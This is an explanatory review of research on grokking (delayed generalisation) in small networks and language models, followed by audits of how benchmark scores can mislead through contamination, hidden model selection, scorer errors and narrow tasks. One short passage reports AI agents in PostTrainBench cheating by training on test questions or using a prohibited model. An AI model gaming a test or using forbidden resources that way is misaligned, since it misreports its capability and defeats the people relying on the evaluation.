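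A shrinking norm cannot be the whole explanation, because Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a case in which the norm grew. They trained a small network on modular addition without weight decay, and its test loss fell long after its training loss. In their view, what changes late is the network's features, the quantities it computes from its input. While the parameters w are still close to their starting values w₀, the network's output f for an input x is approximately

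f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

This is a linear model whose features, ∇f(w₀, x), depend on the random starting values and stay fixed, so training can only change how much weight each one gets. That may be enough to fit the training data but not to generalise. Learning a quadratic function of 100 inputs, for example, takes on the order of 10,000 examples with fixed features, but only on the order of 100 if the features can adapt. Given 1,000 examples, a network may first fit them with its initial features and then generalise once it has learned better ones.

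Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. With a small one, the delay almost vanished, both in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied and in a digit classifier like the one Liu and colleagues had made to grok. The classifier's starting norm had not changed. Large starting parameters therefore probably delay generalisation by keeping the features fixed for longer.

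*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formalises this account, in which training quickly reaches the fixed-feature solution and then drifts slowly towards a better one. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor starting values. The role of the norm is still disputed, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between the norm and the delay as unclear.

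Networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay often fail to generalise at all. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced this to rounding errors. Once a network has fitted its data, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. The scores grow until rounding distorts the softmax, which turns them into probabilities. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the right one scores 22 points higher than each of the others. The other 112 terms in the softmax then add up to only 3 × 10^−8 of the largest term. A computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds 1 + 3 × 10^−8 to exactly 1, so the loss is zero, the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient, and the network stops improving on new cases.

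Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay, even though their norms were rising. The researchers also changed the training rule to remove the part of each step that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised quickly.

Writing the numbers differently had a similar effect. Networks in these experiments normally receive each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols, which makes the sums easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues wrote each number as a random string of 14 bits, training and test accuracy rose together, so the delay is not inherent to modular addition.

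These explanations overlap, because in each the network fits the data quickly and something else happens slowly. None covers every case. Kumar and colleagues saw the norm grow in a network that had no weight decay to favour an efficient circuit. That network also trained on squared error, which doesn't involve a softmax, so softmax rounding errors cannot have caused its delay. Grokking probably has several causes that can occur separately or together.

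### How long the wait is

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the time between memorisation and generalisation when there is weight decay:

T_grok − T_mem ∝ (1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post)

V is the squared norm, written V_mem when the network has memorised the data and V_post after it has grokked. V shrinks at a rate γ, which is roughly proportional to the step size times the weight decay. The formula closely resembles one Liu and colleagues derived in 2022, but Truong and colleagues add a proof, under simplifying assumptions, that the wait can't be much longer or shorter than the formula gives. They also measured 293 training runs. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the wait averaged 1,000 steps, and the formula with the measured rate gave 1,251.

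Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the norm shrink about ten times as fast, which by itself would make the wait ten times shorter. But the logarithm also rises, from 1.94 to 2.28, so the norm has further to fall. The formula therefore predicts a wait that is 10 × 1.94/2.28, or about 8.5 times, shorter. The published figures imply that it fell from about 12,100 steps to about 990, which is 12 times shorter:

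| Weight decay | ln(V_mem/V_post) | Predicted wait (1.0 = wait at weight decay 1.0) | Measured wait on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.28 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agreement is reasonable, since the wait at a weight decay of 1.0 varied by about a third between runs. The formula does less well when the task changes. The wait for multiplication modulo 97 was about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger ratio of norms, but the logarithm of that ratio was only about a fifth larger. For addition, going from modulo 53 to modulo 127 cut the wait by a factor of 3.6 but the logarithm by a factor of only 1.7. The norm evidently affects the wait, but so does something the formula leaves out.

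The formula also fails at high weight decay. At 2.0, only three networks in ten grokked, and they took more than 40,000 steps. At 5.0, none did, because the networks could not memorise the data. None grokked at 0.01 or below either, but those runs stopped after 15,000 steps. They were too short to test the formula, which predicts a wait of over 100,000 steps at 0.01.

### The same delay in a linear model

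Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced a delayed jump in one of the simplest models there is. The model multiplies each of its inputs by a number and adds up the results. Its task is to match a "teacher", another model of the same form, from random examples. The loss is the average squared error, and it falls smoothly on both training and test data. To get an accuracy score, the researchers count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold ε. The accuracy then depends only on the loss L:

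accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L)))

where erf is a standard function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With the loss falling tenfold from each row to the next, this gives:

| Loss divided by ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

The first tenfold fall in the loss adds about five percentage points to the accuracy, and the third adds 43. The accuracy seems to jump even though nothing special happens to the model as the loss passes ε. All-or-nothing scoring can make a language model's ability seem to appear suddenly for the same reason.

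The test score rises later than the training score because training follows the slope of the training loss, and a limited set of random examples constrains some combinations of inputs only weakly. Let r be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, with r less than 1. Late in training, both losses shrink at the same rate, but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². It therefore crosses the threshold later, by approximately

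ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

steps, where η is the step size. With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the delay is about 40 steps. With only 1,111 examples, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss and the delay is about 56,000 steps. This reproduces one of the most striking facts about grokking, that the wait grows enormously as the training set approaches the minimum size.

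Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy and does not mark a change from memorisation to understanding. The model never has a separate memorising solution. It moves steadily towards the teacher's rule and reaches it. It therefore does understand its task by the modest standard of having a correct rule for new cases, though the jump in accuracy doesn't show when it gained that understanding.

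This result does not explain every case of grokking. Kumar and colleagues measured their delays in the loss rather than the accuracy, partly because a convenient threshold can distort accuracy on tasks of this kind. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the test loss stayed high for thousands of epochs and then dropped. Power and colleagues saw the test loss rise first. In Levi's model the test loss falls from the start, so the delay in the other networks involved more than a threshold.

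*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports a delay with a different cause. The model draws a straight line between two classes of points. Early in training, all the points influence where the line goes. Later, the points closest to the boundary dominate, and if one class has more of these, the line shifts away from its correct position. It returns very slowly. Its distance from that position shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps.

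The delay shows up only on some test sets. Suppose the line is off by 0.01 in a 10-by-10 square. On test points spread evenly over the square, the model is about 99.9% accurate. If all the test points lie within 0.01 of the true boundary, it gets an entire class wrong and scores 50%. In one experiment, accuracy on the evenly spread points was essentially perfect after about 100 epochs, while accuracy near the boundary recovered only after about 100,000. Here again, accuracy is a threshold on something that changes smoothly, the position of a line. Vedantam and colleagues say that they do not observe grokking "in its usual form", so their result is best read as another way for a simple model to generalise late.

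Researchers have also found grokking in other simple models. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable model that groks without weight decay or rounding errors. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters.

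### What a late jump is evidence of

A late jump in the test score is weak evidence that a model has come to understand something, because a linear model that changes gradually can also produce one. Networks can also learn a rule without a delay, and treating lateness as the sign of understanding would exclude those that do. The networks that received numbers as strings of 14 bits generalised promptly. Truong and colleagues also trained 15 networks to say whether three particular bits in a longer string contained an odd number of ones, and all of them generalised as soon as they had fitted the training data, or sooner.

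Researchers found a circuit that computes the sums in a network trained on addition modulo 113, and the answers went wrong when they disabled it. This is stronger evidence of understanding than late generalisation, because it would be just as convincing if the network had generalised in its first hundred steps. But it applies only to the networks they studied, so a similar learning curve on another task does not show that a similar circuit exists there.

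Ungrokking adds another way for the training score to mislead, since a network can lose a rule it already had without the score changing.

The same experiments suggest that researchers understand the delay fairly well in small networks. They can now produce, lengthen or remove it, and have correctly predicted some of its consequences. But their explanations concern the speed of training, and mostly do not identify the rule a network will learn.

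### Forecasting the jump

Forecasting when a network will grok is a harder test. Truong and colleagues used their formula to make this forecast as soon as a network finished memorising. Across 60 runs, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average. That is accurate enough to help decide how long to keep training, at least on tasks where the formula works.

An alternative is to watch for a warning sign during training. The norm may be a poor one, since *ILDR* (2026) reports that it typically shifts at or after the jump, although in the runs that Truong and colleagues measured it was already falling beforehand. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the commutator defect, a measure of the shape of the loss around the network's current parameters. In an experiment on translating simple commands into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 networks grokked, and in 11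 of these the signal spiked before the accuracy rose. The length of the warning closely followed a power law:

warning = 0.149 × T^1.18

where T is the number of steps before the network groks. This formula cannot hold for long runs, because its exponent is greater than 1. Beyond about 39,000 steps it gives a warning longer than the whole run, and the slowest networks in the experiment took about 115,000. It also takes T as its input, which is the number a forecaster wants to know. The spike itself is more useful than the fitted law, but 11 runs are too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm.

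*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses false alarms. It reports forecasts for individual runs, with error ranges and a blind test whose terms the researchers fixed in advance. This is the right kind of evidence because two networks with identical settings can grok at different times depending on their random starting values. The researchers also tried an indicator that needed no labelled answers, but it failed when they retested it. Such an indicator would be the most valuable kind for abilities nobody has thought to test.

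## Whether large language models grok

Nobody has shown a large language model grokking in the original sense, which means fitting its whole training set and generalising only much later. Researchers have found shorter delays of this kind in particular skills, and small language models trained on invented facts do grok. The blogger Gwern thinks large models generalise worse than people because they have not grokked, and that a very different kind of training could change this.

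### Why the small result does not carry over

A network learning addition modulo 113 trains on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, but a language model trains on most of its text about once, so it rarely fits the data perfectly and then keeps training on it. Some of the language model's loss is also irreducible.

Large language models also lack a clean test set. Researchers can't hold back 70% of English grammar from training, as they can with sums, so they can't be sure that the model has never seen what they test it on.

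A language model also learns many skills at different times, and the average loss would hide their separate jumps, as it did with Michaud and colleagues' 500 puzzles. If a skill affects the prediction of one token in 1,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 2 when the model learns it, the average loss falls by only 0.002.

### Delayed grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. In place of the missing test set, they tested the models every 100 steps on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

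From each pair, the researchers took a short phrase containing the contrast, in this case "Paula references" or "Paula reference". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed. On five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on exposed pairs than on unexposed ones, in a run of 2,000 steps. When the researchers divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, they rarely saw such long lags.

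The five kinds of grammar came from a benchmark that covers 67. The researchers dropped 19 because the model learned them too early to measure a delay, 27 because it never learned them well enough, and others for practical reasons. Of the remaining six, they kept the five with a significant delay. So delays were common where the researchers could measure them, but the study provides little evidence of how common they are in grammar generally.

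Something other than exposure may have caused the lag. Phrases that appear in a sample of web text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model might learn sentences with common words sooner for that reason alone. The random groups control only for size. A pair also counted as exposed even if its phrase first appeared near the end of the run, after the model had already learned to answer correctly.

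The resemblance to grokking is also loose. At the end of training, the model was still far from fitting its training text. Its training loss was 4.00, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 2%. The delays were short, too. On irregular past participles, the model typically reached 80% on unexposed pairs at about step 1,000, roughly 500 steps after it did so on exposed pairs. In Power and colleagues' division network, the delay was about 100,000 steps.

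The study is better evidence that the average loss hides when a model learns particular skills. Given pairs of sentences that differed in phrases such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", the model preferred the grammatical sentence only 17% of the time at step 200, but 70% by step 500 and 90% by step 2,000. It improved on other kinds of grammar at other times, while the training loss fell smoothly. Developers might use such measurements to decide when a model has trained enough on one type of text.

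### A model with seven billion parameters

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delays in OLMoE, an openly released language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten copies saved during its training. For mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, they compared 10,000 passages from the training data with 10,000 benchmark questions, after removing the questions the model had most likely seen.

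They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They counted a benchmark question as learned from the point after which the model almost always answered it correctly. They then paired groups of passages with groups of questions on similar subjects.

In the paired groups that Li and colleagues examined closely, the model began to answer the questions well only after its loss on the matching passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that it had memorised later. They call this "local grokking". They did not find a single point at which the model had memorised its data and a later one at which it generalised.

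But the word "memorised" is misleading. In one check, Li and colleagues set the threshold for a low loss between 1.5 and 2.0, which means giving the right token a probability of roughly 14 to 22%. A model that had memorised a passage would give most of its tokens a probability near 100%. Because OLMoE saw most passages only once, it could also reach a low loss on a passage before training on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers might have called this generalisation. The delay they found may therefore be the time between predicting mathematical prose fairly well and solving mathematical problems, which is harder.

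Muckatira and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues gave each saved copy further training to follow instructions, which makes it unclear how much of the pattern came from pretraining.

OLMoE is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many small parts, with a router that chooses a few of them for each token. As training continued after the loss levelled off, related passages increasingly took similar routes through the network. In all four subjects, the similarity of these routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at above 0.9 in magnitude, while the training loss did not track accuracy reliably. But these correlations come from at most ten copies of one model, taken from the period when accuracy was already rising. Almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy over such a period. The result does show that a model can keep changing internally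 after its loss levels off.

### Small models that reason in two steps

Researchers have better evidence of grokking in language models trained from scratch on invented facts, because they can control what the model sees. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could combine two facts without writing out the step between them. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, the model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in".

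The model trained on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 invented people or things, and on many two-step combinations of those facts. After 14,000 steps it got over 99% of the training examples right, but had scored at most 9.2% on new combinations. It approached a perfect score on those only after about 50 times as many steps.

The amount each method has to store helps explain why the model eventually switched from memorising to the general method. The training set had 7.2 combinations for each of the 38,000 facts used to make them, so memorising everything meant storing more than 310,000 items. The general method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, because the lower layers of the network look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. This fits the explanation that training gradually favours the more efficient circuit.

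The delay depended on the ratio of combinations to facts. With 18 combinations per fact, there was no delay, because the model scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training examples. Adding more people and facts at the same ratio did not change the pattern.

Even after two million training steps, the model never learned to combine the 2,000 facts that it had seen only on their own. The upper layers had no copy of these facts, because nothing in training had required one. When the task was instead to compare two facts, such as two people's ages, the model could use facts it had seen only on their own, because it looked up both in the same layers.

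Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, traced the gap to the second step. With enough training, their model could use a fact it had seen only in isolation as the first step, but never as the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same asymmetry and finds that a looped network, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, can overcome it. If so, the gap comes from the architecture rather than from too little training.

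Real text may not contain enough combinations for this kind of learning. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) found about 0.5 combinations per fact in a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and estimated that a model needs at least 3.6. When they added artificial facts and combinations, a model with 124 million parameters scored almost 100% on questions that compare two things. Even false facts helped, because they gave the model more practice at combining.

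In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model benefits from the long training that grokking requires. They used networks that share parameters between layers, which can learn to use isolated facts in both steps. One network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but needed about a million to answer the new questions reliably. A second network, trained on many more combinations, answered them reliably within 300,000 steps. Both worked out the intermediate person on the way to the answer, and both learned new facts equally well later.

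A third network produced a typical grokking curve, with a late jump in its score on new questions, but did not learn this method. The researchers had trained it on extra combinations in which the isolated facts appeared only as the second step. It did not find the intermediate person first, and it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. This is what He and colleagues call "fake" grokking. Their results concern one unusual type of network, but they show that the late jump and the expected rule can each occur without the other.

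After learning 2,000 new facts, even the networks with the real circuit could not use a new fact as the second step without much more training. They could often use one as the first step right away, but someone who understood the rule would be able to do both.

### Gwern's proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern writes that a language model can memorise whole pages after training on them once and has far more knowledge than any person, yet makes simple mistakes that a person with half that knowledge would not. Gwern argues that the good memory causes the mistakes. Training takes a model to the nearest arrangement of parameters that predicts its data well, which is mostly a collection of memorised facts and shortcuts. The rules that people learn correspond to a distant arrangement, and ordinary training puts no pressure on the model to reach it.

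He therefore proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of text, chosen to be varied and to repeat as little as possible. That is at least 100,000 parameters per word, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. The step size would repeatedly rise and fall. Large steps would throw the model out of memorised solutions, hence "catapulting", and small steps would let it settle into a better solution.

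Gwern thinks it would be impossibly expensive to make an ordinary language model grok its whole training set, and he does not propose doing so. He expects the model he does propose to look bad for a long time. Its training loss would spike and then fall to new lows, while its performance on new material stayed flat. Eventually it would improve at many tasks at once.

If he is right, researchers' understanding would improve along with the model's. He hopes that a model that had replaced its shortcuts with general rules would be easier to analyze, and that it would also have learned moral rules that hold in new situations. The hope for easier analysis is plausible but optimistic, because researchers still disagree about how a tiny network adds two numbers, even though the network has learned a correct rule.

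Sean Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, thinks the argument works without the comparison to brains. He finds it hard to dispute that language models generalise worse than people. Since people show that better generalisation is possible, he sees no obvious reason why neural networks couldn't generalise better than they do now. He is less sure that language contains rules as deep as the rule behind a table of sums, though he thinks there is good reason to believe it does. He doesn't say whether Gwern is right, but hopes a large lab will try the experiment. He doubts a lab would keep paying for it, because it would cost billions of dollars and look like a failure until it succeeded.

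The premise about generalisation needs newer evidence. One of Gwern's main examples is that models as good as GPT-4 had not learned true arithmetic, and models have improved greatly since then. Even if models generalise worse than people, a lack of grokking is only one possible reason. Architecture may be another, since changing it in the experiments with two-step questions fixed a failure that two million steps of training had not.

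The small experiments also give little support to the idea that scarce data produces deeper rules. Power and colleagues found that networks took longer to generalise when they had less data, and Varma and colleagues found that too little data could make a network lose a rule it had already learned. Wang and colleagues found that a model learned faster when each fact appeared in more combinations, and that a bigger model did not change the pattern. Gwern wants a varied dataset with the bare minimum of examples for each skill, which could leave many skills with too few examples for the rule to be worth learning. He would presumably answer that large steps and heavy regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay) make memorising harder. That might work, but nobody has tested it at close to the size he has in mind.

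### Evidence from training on little data

Goedecke cites two results against the proposal. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train a good language model on very little text, has run for four years without producing a model that generalises dramatically better. Another group trained a model with 9 billion parameters on limited data and also saw no large improvement.

He expects Gwern to reply that these models were far too small and perhaps trained too briefly. Gwern's smallest model would indeed have over 1,000 times as many parameters as the 9-billion-parameter model, but one could say the same of almost any failure, that the model was too small or its training too short. These results are moderate evidence against the idea that limited data alone leads to a leap, and weak evidence about a model with 10 trillion parameters.

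Gwern also cites recent work by Kim and colleagues (2025) and a project called NanoGPT Slowrun. In both, researchers got more out of limited text by using larger models, strong regularisation and many passes through the data. These results support part of his recipe, but they are not yet evidence for his explanation, because a model could use its data more efficiently without ever making a sudden leap.

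He also suggests a much cheaper test. Researchers would train small models on arithmetic, some in the usual way and some by catapulting, and compare them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems. The catapulted models might do worse at first and on average. But if he is right, their scores on the hard problems should improve faster as training is scaled up, and researchers should find a valid arithmetic algorithm inside them. If the catapulted models failed this test, it would be harder to blame the failure on their size.

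### What would settle it

People who say that language models grok and people who say that they don't are often describing different things:

| Who uses the term | What comes first | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Nearly perfect answers on the training examples | Correct answers on the rest of the same table |
| Li and colleagues | A low, stable loss on some training passages | Correct answers to benchmark questions on a similar subject |
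| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy on grammar whose key phrase is in the training text | 80% accuracy on the same kind of grammar without that exposure |
| Gwern | Memorisation of a small, varied set of texts | Much better generalisation across many tasks |

A model could show the delays that Li and Muckatira measured and still lack the broad generalisation that Gwern wants. Discussing a paper that claims to find grokking in language models, Goedecke similarly argues that a model probably has to memorise some facts before it can generalise from them, so ordinary learning will tend to look like grokking. When people say that language models don't grok, he takes them to mean that at least one more giant leap is to come.

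The gap between two accuracy curves cannot distinguish delayed generalisation from gradual learning, because any skill that improves more slowly will cross a threshold later. Their shape is more informative. In one run by Muckatira and colleagues, accuracy on unexposed sentences beginning with "There" passed 70% at step 800 and 80% only at step 1,400, which looks gradual. Accuracy on one type of subject-verb agreement passed 70%, 75% and 80% at the same checkpoint, but the model's preference for the grammatical sentence had already been growing steadily for several hundred steps.

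A cleaner test would put invented facts into the training text of an otherwise ordinary language model. Researchers would choose at random which combinations of those facts to include, so that common words could not explain why the model did better on included combinations than on omitted ones. If the model grokked, it would handle the included combinations almost perfectly while the probability it gave to the right answers for the omitted ones stayed near chance, then rose much later. If that probability rose from the start, only more slowly, the model would be learning gradually. Researchers would also have to check how the model got the new answers, because otherwise they could mistake the "fake" grokking that He and colleagues describe for real grokking. They could, for example, alter the network's internal representation of the intermediate person and see whether the answer changed to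 match.

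## Audits of benchmarks: when scores stop measuring the ability

Most claims about what large language models can do rest on benchmark scores, so the claim that capability has outrun understanding depends on how well those scores measure ability. Recent audits have found scores that were off by around 20 points or more, some too high and some too low. They have also found tests on which the best models score the same, even though some of those models do much better work than others.

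### Four ways to misread one test

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. In one, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must calculate how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show the difference between an ability and the test of it. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems, and a response counts as correct only if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a score on the task is evidence of the ability.

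A model's score on GSM8K can be misleading in four ways. The model may have seen the test problems and their answers during training, which is called contamination. Its developers may have tested many versions and published only the best score, or trained the model heavily on problems in GSM8K's style. The scorer may make mistakes. One widely used scoring program takes the last number in a response, so it would read "He writes 624 pages over 52 weeks" as the answer 52 instead of 624. Finally, the task may be too narrow for the ability. GSM8K needs only the four basic operations and its answers are positive whole numbers, so a model could legitimately score 100% and still be poor at most of mathematics.

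Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. While nobody is trying to raise GSM8K scores, a model that does well on it is probably good at the kind of reasoning it tests. Once companies compete over the score, they have a reason to look for other ways to raise it, and the easiest may not involve any reasoning. This pressure makes contamination and tuning more likely. A bad scorer or a badly chosen task can make scores misleading even without this pressure.

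### Writing the test again

The most direct check for contamination is to write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without AI help, and called the set GSM1k.

The comparison works only if the new GSM1k problems are no harder than the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

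Models scored up to 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Small drops mean little, because the scores of a model that gets 80% of such problems right could easily differ by three points between two tests of this size by chance.

Models with larger drops also tended to give GSM8K's own problems a higher probability, which is consistent with partial memorisation. But these probabilities accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops, so other factors, such as training on very similar problems, probably contributed.

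The best models may have shown no drop because their developers were more careful to keep the test out of the training data, or because the models reasoned well enough not to need the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model only. Even models with clear drops could solve new problems. Contamination had inflated Phi-2's score, which fell by 6% on GSM1k, but the model still got more than half of the new problems right.

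These results are for models available in mid-2024. Newer evidence is more scattered and mixed. According to an OpenAI report cited in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software, increasingly reflected how much of that software a model had seen during training. But *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret, and which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Some recent progress therefore carries over to material that models have probably not practised.

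AI agents can now contaminate a test themselves. In PostTrainBench, an agent must train another model to do well on a benchmark. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that PostTrainBench's auditors found 11 of 90 runs in which the agent cheated by putting test questions into the training data or using a prohibited model.

### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical formula turns millions of these votes into ratings. Users ask new questions every day, so nobody can memorise the test, but developers can still choose which models to enter.

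*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 versions are equally good and their measured ratings have independent random errors, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions increase the lead needed to be convincing about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how similar the related versions are.

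Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had together received under a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Most of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in few contests. They disclose this. The organisers, LMArena, disputed much of the study, writing in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it contained several incorrect claims and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. According to The Decoder, they also denied that entering several versions automatically gives a company an advantage. The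 blogger Simon Willison was disappointed with their first reply, in which they stressed that the Arena publishes scores only for the models companies release. He thought this missed the point, because a company that can quietly drop its losing versions has a strong incentive to game the system.

The organisers are right that new votes correct random error. A version that scored well by luck in private testing will lose that advantage once thousands of new people vote. But new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from voters liking one version more, and what voters like may not be what makes a model more capable. The organisers promised to mark some ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, which suggests that they took part of the criticism seriously.

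On many leaderboards, the gaps between models are too small to interpret even without hidden testing. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six older benchmarks. In 391 of the pairs, the lead was too small to count as evidence that the higher-ranked model was better. One of the other three leads would also be too small if the developer had secretly tested as few as three versions.

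### When the scorer is wrong

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on tests that include airline customer service. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. HAL ran nine models with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the airline test. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that general-purpose scaffolds make agents less accurate.

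*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) used HAL's published records to trace the gap to the grader. The test scores a conversation only if it formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message without formally ending the conversation, so the grader never ran and the leaderboard recorded a failure. The grader had run on 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's. When Liu graded the rest by the same rule, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the two agents tied. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning, but left the old scores in place.

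Most of the improvement in the corrected score came from tasks in which the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Liu's regrading makes the comparison between the scaffolds fair, but 43% probably still overestimates how often the agent can help a customer.

SWE-bench Verified scores can be too high because some of the tests it runs on each repaired program are too weak to catch a bad repair. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that, for the median agent, stronger tests reject 17.7% of the repairs that had passed. At that rate, an agent with a published score of 78% would drop to about 64%. Graders can also be too strict. The paper cites an audit of OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use, in which about one in six recorded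 failures was really a success.

A benchmark's scorer can overstate some models' accuracy and understate others'. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examines tests that ask models about images. When the official scorer for one of these tests fails to identify which option a model chose, it selects the option most similar to the text of the response, sometimes even when the choice was clear. Compared with a careful reading of the same responses, official scorers of this kind raised one model's accuracy by 22 points and lowered another's by 19, so no single correction would fix both.

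These errors also limit what an accurate forecast of a benchmark score can show about ability. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores to within about two points, but they were predicting the output of a particular scorer. If that scorer makes consistent errors, an accurate forecast of the score can still be far off as an estimate of ability.

### When the task is not the ability

Even a benchmark with no leaks, no hidden testing and a perfect scorer may measure less than its name suggests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares tests of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but it has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that no benchmark can stand for an ability as vague as language understanding, because any benchmark is a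 finite set of questions that someone chose.

Bean and colleagues checked how benchmark makers deal with this problem. From 46,114 articles at leading conferences, they used keywords and an AI model to narrow the search to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose 445 that had introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers answered the same questions about each:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of articles |
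|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores | 16.0% |
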